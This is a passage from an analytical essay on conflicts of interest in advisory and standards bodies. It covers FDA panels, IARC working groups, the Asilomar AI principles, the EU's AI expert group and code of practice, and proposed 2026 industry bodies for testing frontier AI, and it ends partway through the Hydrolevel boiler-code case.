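The effect of disclosure on public trust is harder to establish. When the FDA surveyed audience members at its meetings, 59 per cent were satisfied with its procedures for conflicts of interest and 11 per cent were dissatisfied. But people who attend drug hearings are hardly typical of the public, and a survey taken under one set of rules cannot show how people would have responded under another. Experiments have found that disclosure can lower trust in an adviser but increase the pressure to follow the advice, perhaps because refusing it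 then looks like an accusation. Higher trust is also a doubtful goal by itself, because people would be worse off if they trusted a panel more after hearing its members' ties but the advice was as biased as before.

The FDA's drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and eight times in 2021, leaving less data for studies like these. Some people also want panels to stop voting, arguing that votes constrain the regulator. Without votes, nobody could repeat Lurie's study. He opposed the change in testimony for CSPI (2024), the consumer organisation he had since joined, although he called the link he had found between ties and votes "small".

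### Recusal and its cost

Recusal is a stronger remedy than disclosure, but the FDA used it sparingly. In Lurie's study, committee members were recused in 22 cases, about 1 per cent of their appearances, and the transcripts included a reason in four. In one of those four cases, the member had invented a competing product. He disclosed his interest and then spoke at the public session of the same meeting.

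Lurie and colleagues wanted the FDA to exclude everyone with a large financial tie. They noted that seven of the 16 committees had rates of ties of 20 per cent or less, and inferred that the FDA could find enough independent experts if it tried. But the rates ranged from 10 per cent on the reproductive drugs committee to 51 per cent on the anaesthetics committee, so some fields may have far fewer independent specialists than others.

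Excluding people can also leave a panel without the knowledge it needs. In 2005, no cardiologist took part when a committee discussed whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

### The invited specialist

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has a rule meant to avoid that choice. Since 1972 it has published evaluations of whether chemicals, occupations, viruses and other exposures can cause cancer. It judges only this hazard and leaves others to work out the risk at a given dose. A working group of outside scientists meets for about a week, reviews the published studies and assigns each exposure to a category, by majority vote if its members cannot agree.

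Cogliano, Baan and colleagues, all IARC scientists, explain in *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* (2004) that companies pay for many cancer studies, so some of the people who know most about a substance have received company money. IARC wanted both the best-qualified experts and evaluations that nobody could call biased, so it created a separate role, the invited specialist, for experts with conflicts of interest.

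| | Working group member | Invited specialist | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May have a conflict of interest | No | Yes, if disclosed | Yes, if disclosed |
| May draft text on how people are exposed | Yes | Yes | No |
| May draft text on the evidence about cancer | Yes | No | No |
| May speak in discussions | Yes | Yes | If the chair allows it |
| May chair a meeting | Yes | No | No |
| May take part in the evaluation or vote on it | Yes | No | No |

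Members and invited specialists serve in a personal capacity. IARC assumes that observers serve whoever sent them and forbids them to lobby. For instance, IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018) disclosed that one observer at a 2018 meeting on IARC's procedures worked for a consulting firm that the American Beverage Association had paid to prepare comments.

IARC's rule lets company experts share what they know, but gives them less control over the result than they had on the earlier panels. Company experts wrote drafts for ACGIH and voted in Cincinnati. IARC's invited specialists cannot vote, and they may draft only the part on how people are exposed, where company experience is likely to be most useful. They can still tell the group that it has misread a study. OEHHA, California's office for assessing environmental health hazards, adds that the role protects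 the specialists' integrity, presumably because they never have to vote on a sponsor's product.

The agency defines a conflict broadly. A job, shares, consulting work or research grants can all count, and so can money that goes to the expert's department or that the expert hopes to receive later. IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019) describes how the agency posts the names of proposed members about two months before a meeting, so that anyone can report a conflict that a member has not disclosed.

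The same report lets working groups use unpublished studies only if enough information is public for outsiders to judge the methods and results and to check for selective reporting. The kind of letters and telephone calls ACGIH relied on would fail this test. But a strict rule on unpublished data would also have excluded the confidential Dow findings that led ACGIH to lower its vinyl chloride limit in 1971.

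### Industry's complaints about IARC

Some scientists think that even limited exclusion deprives panels of too much expertise. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* argues that barring everyone who has worked with food companies would favour people who study diet and disease statistically over people with practical knowledge of food. The invited specialist role partly answers this objection because it lets practical experts join the discussion, but whoever drafts the text still decides which of their points to include. A panel that excludes industry altogether, as the International AI Safety Report does, has to get practical knowledge some other way.

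The loss is probably smaller for IARC than it would be for a body that sets exposure limits, because a working group can usually judge from published studies whether a substance can cause cancer.

The American Chemistry Council, which represents US chemical companies, complained that IARC's 2019 rules still lacked independent outside peer review and clear guidance on judging the quality of studies. IARC's advisory group said that several rounds of review inside the working group are more rigorous than a journal's peer review. They may be more thorough, but they are not independent, because the people who check each draft also sign the final evaluation. An outside reviewer could catch errors that the whole group shares.

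Critics also say the rules on conflicts are one-sided. Nelson Mullins' *IARC Releases Its Priority Evaluation List for 2025-2029*, from an American law firm, charges that IARC has excluded people with company ties while admitting scientists who testified for plaintiffs suing over the same exposures. If true, this is a serious inconsistency, because expert witnesses, like company consultants, are paid by one side. The 2019 advisory group partly addressed the complaint. Members must now refrain from paid consulting and expert-witness work on the topic until IARC publishes the evaluation, but after that they can still be paid to testify about a classification they helped to decide. Schachtman (2026) also accuses IARC of a "gatekeeping conflict of interest".

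More than a hundred scientists defended the agency in Pearce, Blair and colleagues (2015), *IARC Monographs*. To answer the charge that working groups are too quick to find cancer hazards, they counted the results for about 970 agents:

| Classification | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Carcinogenic to humans | 12% |
| Probably carcinogenic | 7% |
| Possibly carcinogenic | 29% |
| Not classifiable | 52% |
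| Probably not carcinogenic | Under 1% (one agent) |

The count rules out the crudest version of the charge, that IARC condemns nearly everything it examines. It can't show that the classifications are right, because nobody knows what share of the agents truly belongs in each category. IARC also picks agents that people already suspect of causing cancer, and "not classifiable" means that the evidence was too weak to decide, not that the agent was found safe.

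Pearce and colleagues also addressed the complaint that members who have studied a substance will favour their own results. They replied that a meeting usually covers several agents, so only a few members have worked on any one of them, and that those few can answer technical questions. This is reasonable, although a few respected specialists can sway a group that knows less about the subject. Many of the defenders had served on working groups, so they were partly judging their own work. IARC's definition of a conflict covers non-financial interests, but it is much easier to ask scientists to declare their shares than a theory they have long defended.

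## AI principles and the European code of practice

IARC lets company scientists advise its working groups but not vote. The best-known early principles for artificial intelligence were drawn up without this distinction. In January 2017, company executives, professors and campaigners discussed the same draft and answered the same survey at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

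The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that entrepreneurs and academics founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, hosted the event. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists seven people on the scientific organising committee. Four were university professors. The others were Peter Norvig of Google, Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who later led the study of AI-designed proteins. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla, was one of the sponsors. According to *Participants & Attendees* (FLI, 2017), he had also co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman, and both men attended.

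The organisers of the Asilomar conference wrote the first draft of its AI principles. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they read existing reports, made a long list of opinions about how to manage AI, and looked for overlaps. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the list heavily. At the conference, small groups proposed changes, sometimes producing several versions of one principle, and everyone was surveyed at the end on which versions they supported. The published list has 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of participants.

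IIIM, an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, put the number of participants at 150. If a principle needed 90 per cent agreement and everyone answered, sixteen people could have kept it off the list. The programme names 18 speakers from technology companies or from OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Together they could have blocked any principle they all opposed, though there is no sign that they tried. Such a high threshold also favours wording that hardly anyone objects to.

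The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) state that AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives, and that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Systems that improve or copy themselves should face "strict safety and control measures". The list does not specify who would impose those measures or what would happen to a company that ignored them. It has 5,720 signatures, and signing it required very little of a company's staff. Guru Banavar, a vice president at IBM, said people must be able to control access to the data they generate, but his signature did not oblige IBM to change any product.

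Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that FLI took from the 1975 meeting both its venue and the premise that the people who develop a technology are best placed to set the terms of public debate and regulation. They think this premise suits AI even less than it suited genetics. The biologists of 1975 mostly had public funding and were discussing laboratory accidents, which they understood. Many of the people behind the 2017 meeting had money at stake, and they spent a good deal of time on superintelligence when existing AI systems were already harming people.

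Blue and Hogan describe a meeting in 2000, attended by many of the 1975 organisers, which concluded that the old model no longer worked, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 moratorium, wrote in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should seek common cause with the public as early as possible. He warned that it would "simply be too late" once company scientists dominated research.

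Blue and Hogan overstate how closed the meeting was. They list Meredith Whittaker among the leading critical scholars who were absent, but Conn's caption to the group photograph includes her. Speakers also came from Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union. Blue and Hogan are right that the general public had no say in the agenda, but their attendance figure of over 1,000 is far too high.

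Blue and Hogan's claim that the process served to strengthen industry's control is harder to accept. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Blue and Hogan see the letter as another way of strengthening that control, because it left laboratories and outside experts to write the safety rules during the pause. Their complaint about who would write the rules is reasonable, but an organisation protecting developers' profits would have been unlikely to ask them to stop this training.

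### How the EU's expert group dropped its red lines

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to write ethics guidelines and then recommend policies. Its call for applicants was for up to 30 members, but the Commission appointed 52, only four of them philosophers. According to slides for the European Parliament by Metzinger (2019), a philosopher from the University of Mainz who belonged to the group, 23 members came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society.

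In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta included lobbying associations and counted 26 industry members, half the group. They also reported a complaint from Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times. SAP had an employee in the group and belonged to a lobbying association with a seat, and the group's chair sat on SAP's supervisory board.

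The Commission's conflict-of-interest rules did little to change this balance, because they screened members serving in a personal capacity but not those representing companies. In an answer to a parliamentary question, Breton (2022), the commissioner responsible, listed the group's final members as 23 from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from "civil society and government agencies". Four of those ten came from public bodies and the other six from civil society.

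Metzinger's main complaint was about red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to propose some. After several workshops they listed autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by governments, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed the group to delete the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from the whole document. Pachl said that the terms' removal was ensured by Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who ran DigitalEurope, a lobbying association whose members included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft.

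In the draft the group published in December 2018, the proposed bans had become examples of "critical concerns". Microsoft, which had no seat of its own, told the public consultation that this was the right approach. Bonefeld-Dahl would not comment to Klöver and Fanta. In a Wired article that the Dukakis Institute reprinted as *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, she said the group's work had been balanced and that Europe needed to avoid both misusing AI and holding back innovation.

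Smuha (2019), the group's coordinator, offered a better defence of its membership in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, explaining that the Commission wanted more than another list of principles. The guidelines start from four principles, derive seven requirements, and turn each into questions for developers to ask about their own systems. Engineers and companies that use AI could clearly help with that, but it is less clear why they should have had so much influence over whether governments may score their citizens, since engineers have no special expertise on that question. In a reply to Smuha, Molavi (2019) questioned the group's diversity and argued that it needed effective red lines.

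Industry was not responsible for every deletion. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious or escape human control. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. The section was reduced to a footnote. Smuha recalls that this subject divided the group more sharply than any other and also split the more than 500 people who commented on the draft. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019), who had helped Metzinger with some unsuccessful proposals, shared Metzinger's disappointment with the result.

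The group's working method helps explain both losses. Metzinger's slides show that its meetings aimed for consensus, which gives great power to anyone willing to hold out. Two professors could get a section removed by holding out, so the 26 industry members did not need a majority to remove a phrase. Bergmann's role also shows that a company's employee may want stricter rules than its lobbyists do.

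Metzinger called the process "ethics washing", meaning the use of ethical debates to delay or replace regulation. The group had stopped discussing new laws in November 2018 so that it could finish the guidelines. In an op-ed that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he described the guidelines as a compromise he was not proud of, but also as the best in the world on the subject.

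If companies hoped that the guidelines would prevent a law, they were disappointed. The Commission proposed an AI Act in 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024. The European Commission has said that the group's seven requirements guided its legislative work. Three of the four proposed red lines also came back in some form:

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Banned where it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
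| Automated identification by facial recognition | Banned for live police use in public places, with exceptions |
| AI systems that conceal what they are | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |

The expert group had settled for calling certain uses of AI "concerns", but elected lawmakers banned some of them five years later. This supports Metzinger's view that such decisions belong in a democratic process. The guidelines may still have helped by listing the uses.

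### Writing the code of practice

The AI Act also covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and power chatbots. The companies that put these models on the market, called providers, must document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* blames the technology industry for some of the Act's vagueness, saying that industry lobbying helped weaken the duties on these models, most of them during a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023.

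The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code. They had to be free of conflicts of interest and were split between four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who had spoken at Asilomar in 2017, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. About a thousand people took part, from AI companies, universities, campaign groups and organisations of authors and publishers. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version came out in July 2025. Unlike at ACGIH, the companies commented on the text but did not write it.

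Unlike other participants, the providers had a series of separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, regards this as privileged access. There is a reasonable case for such meetings. Only the providers know how they test their models, and they may not want to discuss this in front of competitors and hundreds of strangers. The chairs also needed to find out whether a requirement was possible before imposing it.

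A provider in a small meeting can explain at length why a requirement is too expensive, and nobody in the room has a reason to dispute it. A campaign group that submits written comments cannot answer an argument it has not heard. The chairs' independence protects them from a financial motive to agree, but they still hear the providers' side more often and in more detail. If the Commission published what each provider asked for at the workshops, outsiders could compare the requests with the next draft and see which were adopted.

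### What changed in the safety chapter

The most disputed change came in the third draft, in March 2025. Earlier drafts had included large-scale discrimination among the risks that providers of the most advanced models would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks providers could choose to consider, along with other threats to fundamental rights and democracy.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, joined other former negotiators in writing to the Commission to object. Fortune (2025) reported that they also met officials from the Commission's AI Office, and that Benifei left hopeful that the final code would reverse the changes. The Commission told Fortune that it would answer the letter in due course and that it "reserves its position at this stage pending the final draft." Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology,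 had already insisted that the EU applied its technology rules fairly to companies from every country.

The final code went part of the way back. It names four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and consider fundamental rights when they do, but discrimination did not return to the compulsory list.

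The change suited the companies, because a shorter list means less testing, but that does not prove that they caused it. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker software can discriminate against job applicants, so an independent lawyer could have recommended the same change. Carpenter and Moss's tests for capture would require evidence beyond the timing that the companies sought the change and that their pressure brought it about.

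### Who signed, and what signing means

By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. This refusal is some evidence that the industry did not get everything it wanted, although most of Meta's largest competitors evidently found the final text tolerable.

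Signing the code is voluntary, but providers must meet the legal duties it covers whether or not they sign. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information from providers, evaluate their models, order them to reduce a risk and fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

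A provider that signs the code can use it to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and the Commission will focus on checking whether the provider keeps its commitments. A provider that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way, and can expect more questions about how. The Act also tells the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not guarantee immunity, since a company could still fail to do what it promised.

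This gives the code's wording considerable legal force. Unlike the volunteers behind ACGIH's 1968 list, the providers who attended the workshops knew from the start that the code would be the easiest way to comply with a binding act. If they could persuade the chairs to drop a test, they would probably never have to justify leaving it out.

### The European standards committee

The code may be temporary. Under the Act, providers can rely on it only until the EU has a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the Commission requests and then recognises in law. A company that follows such a standard gets a stronger benefit called a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, run the joint committee that writes the AI standards. So far its work has mainly concerned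 "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps choose job applicants.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the bodies that set AI standards as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. By its count, companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the members of the committee it examined. The campaigners sorted people by employer, which is a fair way to find out who takes part but only a rough guide to what they want, since a consultant might advise Microsoft or a trade union. The count also doesn't show who decides, because national standards bodies send the experts and cast the formal votes on a finished standard.

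Companies probably dominate because writing a standard takes years of meetings, and a large company can pay an employee to attend them all, whereas a small charity usually cannot. Corporate Europe Observatory gives the example of Oracle, an American database company. An Oracle executive wrote on LinkedIn that the company would help to make the standards "ethical, trustworthy, and accessible to all". The campaigners grant that Oracle has technical expertise. Their stronger objection is that the committee's standards also cover how to prevent violations of people's fundamental rights. Oracle's engineers may know how to measure a system's error rate, but that does not qualify them to decide how many wrongly rejected job applicants are acceptable.

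Paying civil society experts to attend would help with this problem. So would leaving such judgements to lawmakers and asking the committee only how to measure the results. The second option is simpler in theory, but technical and moral choices are often hard to separate. For example, someone has to choose which groups of applicants to compare before anyone can measure whether software treats them equally.

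### A report without company authors

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads, takes the opposite approach to membership, since none of its experts is supposed to be affiliated with industry. Governments asked for the report to get a shared account of what advanced AI can do, what dangers it poses and how people might reduce them. The first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 expert contributors, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. The experts have full control over the content.

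How strict this rule is depends on what counts as an affiliation. A rule that excluded only company employees would let in a professor whose laboratory relied on a grant from Google. But AI companies fund a lot of academic research and often hire the people who do it, so a rule as broad as IARC's might exclude many of the leading specialists.

Company authors are less necessary to the report than the companies' advice was to the code, because the report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies. Writing it does not require knowing whether a particular test would delay a product by a month. Companies could comment on a draft, which let them point out technical mistakes without controlling the text. The report can also cite sources that have not been through a journal's peer review if its writers judge them to be original, influential and open about their methods and limitations.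 AI companies publish much of their research on their own websites, so a stricter rule would exclude a lot of relevant evidence.

However, the authors cannot assess what the companies do not disclose. In a 2024 index of 14 major AI developers, most scored poorly for publishing information about how they reduce risks. The missing information matters most for dangers on which experts disagree, such as AI-assisted biological attacks, because developers hold some of the most relevant test results. Kehoe's critics had a similar difficulty with lead until the government began measuring city air itself.

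## The 2026 plans for an AI industry standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would test the most capable models before companies released them. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a similar body together. Hassabis had wanted the federal government to supervise his proposed body, but the three companies were going ahead without the government.

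### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, argued that companies and countries were racing so hard that AI was advancing faster than anyone could understand it. He wanted the United States to create a standards body that would write tests for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping people make biological weapons. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests related to national security. The body could also check whether a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safety guardrails.

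The tests would cover only "frontier" models, those that score above certain thresholds on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that the body would choose and keep updating. They could apply to models from any country, including open models that anyone can download. Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis said in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year.

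Industry would provide most of the money, because large-scale testing takes a lot of computing power and the body would have to compete with AI companies for staff. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Fortune (2026) presumed that AI companies would have seats too. Hassabis did not say how many seats each group would get, so company executives could outvote the independent experts.

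He was more specific about the tests, which the body would at first develop in consultation with the developers. It would eventually write secret tests of its own so that nobody could train a model to pass them. This is a sensible precaution, but the essay does not require the secret tests to be in place before testing becomes compulsory. The first compulsory tests could therefore be ones that the developers had helped to write.

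Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, preferred a federal agency that could block the release of models from its first day. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration for this reason. Amodei and Hassabis agreed that the United States should take the lead and that rules should apply only to the most powerful models, but they disagreed about whether the government alone should have the final say.

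### FINRA and the agency above it

Hassabis took his model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses people who sell securities, monitors trading for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members' fees pay for this work. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms.

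Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop doing that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees FINRA. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, can change them, inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals from the firms and brokers it punishes. Anyone who loses before the SEC can appeal to a federal court.

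The history of FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, showed why such a body needs a supervisor. The NASD both owned and policed the Nasdaq stock market, where dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never used the odd eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices, their profit, at a quarter of a dollar or more. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that the dealers had too much influence over the NASD, which had failed to act on signs of misconduct. The SEC censured the NASD, which agreed to spend $100 million more on enforcement over five years and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its boards.

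Christie and Schultz could spot the pattern because researchers had access to the dealers' quotes. Outsiders don't have similar access to unreleased AI models, so they would find it much harder to notice that an AI standards body was being lenient with its members.

The SEC's oversight also helps make FINRA's powers lawful. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court applied the constitutional principle that a private body may exercise government power only under a public agency's control. The same principle would apply to an AI body that could keep models off the market.

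No agency is the obvious choice to supervise an AI standards body. According to Fortune, the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That may explain why, according to a July Bloomberg report cited in a CNN story on Scripps News, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering an AI regulator that would answer to the SEC. The SEC has experience supervising private regulators, but it has no particular expertise in biological weapons or deceptive software. Congress would probably have to pass a law to give the job to a better-qualified agency.

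### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Most of what is publicly known about the three companies' plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before 12 September, when Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate their testing and auditing. CNN's sources, also unnamed, traced the talks to Hassabis's essay. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea.

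A fuller report followed on 24 September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* summarises the tasks that The Information described:

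- supporting outside organisations that test models before release
- writing guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- defining how developers' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice
- setting the qualifications that independent auditors need

Members of the working group preparing the plan disagreed about whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already evaluates models, but some members thought it had too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly and wanted the Authority to run additional tests. Testing was the main purpose of the body Hassabis had proposed. An Authority that only wrote standards would be much cheaper, but it would have to rely on others' accounts of what the models could do.

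The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. According to Asianet Newsable, the White House told them to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the partnership stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Some company representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later.

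Congress was not pressing for a larger role either. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that the companies had "no consensus" and that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology. He wanted the companies to work out standards with the government.

The plan that emerged is considerably weaker than the model it started from:

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The planned Authority, as reported in September |
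|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Writes rules, licenses brokers, monitors trading | Tests frontier models before release | Sets standards for testing, incident reports and auditors, and may test models |
| Who must take part | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | Nobody at first, later anyone who deploys a frontier model in the US | Nobody |
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal government | None |
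| Penalty | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Once testing is compulsory, a model that fails stays off the US market | Not yet specified |

The Authority would have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which backs up the electricity companies' inspections of one another. The White House had its own voluntary system, under which developers could submit models for review up to 30 days before release. But it had not published which models were eligible or how the review worked, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the system served the same purpose as the Commission.

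### The people considered for the top jobs

According to Asianet Newsable, the working group considered two former officials for chief executive. Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, had advised the Trump administration on AI policy, and Arati Prabhakar had directed the White House science office under President Biden. The shortlist for chair reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor. The names suggest that the companies wanted someone politicians would listen to, but they do not show that any of these people had agreed to serve.

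The possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Christiano advised CAISI and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He is an expert, but he would have a clear conflict of interest in helping to judge OpenAI's models. The Authority could let him join the discussion but not the vote, as the International Agency for Research on Cancer does with its invited specialists.

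A respected chair can help a new body only if the companies can't easily replace her. If three companies choose the chair, provide the budget and can leave whenever they like, even an independent-minded chair will have to consider how far she can push them. The founders could reduce this problem by providing several years' funding in advance, giving the chair a fixed term and letting people outside the industry appoint her successor. These arrangements would be better evidence of the Authority's independence than the names on its shortlist.

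### Cartel or safety body?

In a blog post on 13 September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

Ordinary safety rules can unintentionally hurt small competitors. A 30-day review delays every company's release, but a company with one main product may suffer more than Google. Auditor qualifications could make audits expensive, and a large company can spread that expense over far more sales. The proposed power to coordinate a slowdown comes closest to a cartel, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. It might also be the most useful power in an emergency, since a developer that paused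 alone could lose customers to a rival that did not.

Hassabis had offered a partial answer in an essay two months earlier. His proposal would exempt companies whose models fell below the frontier, so a smaller company might never have to submit a model for testing. It would also let any organisation that met the threshold qualify, and give open-source developers a voice on the board. But the body would set the threshold, and the plan reported in September came from just three companies. The exemption addresses a complaint about costs better than it addresses Gomez's question about who writes the rules.

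Gomez has a commercial interest of his own, because the Authority's approval could reassure cautious customers and help his rivals sell to them. His objection could still be right. The companies could test his motives by offering Cohere a vote on the standards and seeing whether it accepted.

CNN, citing Politico, reported that Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea in a phone call that summer. CNN did not give his reasons. His opposition matters because a voluntary body cannot make Meta join, and its members may be less willing to delay their own models if Meta can release one at any time.

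Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also preferred to leave safety to individual companies. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that he told a meeting in Scotland in September that each company was responsible for deploying its models safely, and that he argued against a coordinated pause. Days later he told the journalist Ezra Klein that if the labs could not make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down". Presumably someone other than the labs would have to decide when to do that. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so a pause could cost it a lot of money.

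Google, OpenAI and Anthropic either declined to comment to CNN or did not respond. But earlier that month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had told reporters that shared safety standards and international coordination "need to be priorities now". He said OpenAI was discussing possible standards with outside organisations and would have more to share in the coming months.

The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce federal antitrust law, has objected to antitrust exemptions for AI companies. The companies have a reasonable argument for some protection, because their lawyers may otherwise advise them not to discuss a joint delay. But a broad exemption would remove one of the few outside checks on an unsupervised body. A narrower exemption could cover exchanges of safety information and pauses that a public agency had approved, while leaving agreements on prices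 or customers illegal.

### Hydrolevel and the liability of standards bodies

The Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows how a company's employee can misuse a safety committee against a competitor. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is a private association whose volunteers write a safety code for boilers. The code was officially voluntary, but 46 US states had adopted parts of it into law.

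The dispute concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water falls too low. A company called McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for decades. Hydrolevel, a much smaller firm, sold a version with a short time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. The case then unfolded as follows:

1. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer.
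2. They planned a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin both helped to draft it, and McDonnell & Miller sent it.
3. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the answer. It warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during a delay. ASME sent this out on its own letterhead without putting it to the whole subcommittee.
4. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the answer to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe.
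5. Hydrolevel complained to ASME the next year. By then James had become the subcommittee's chairman. He stayed out of its discussion of the complaint, but then helped to draft a critical sentence in the reply.

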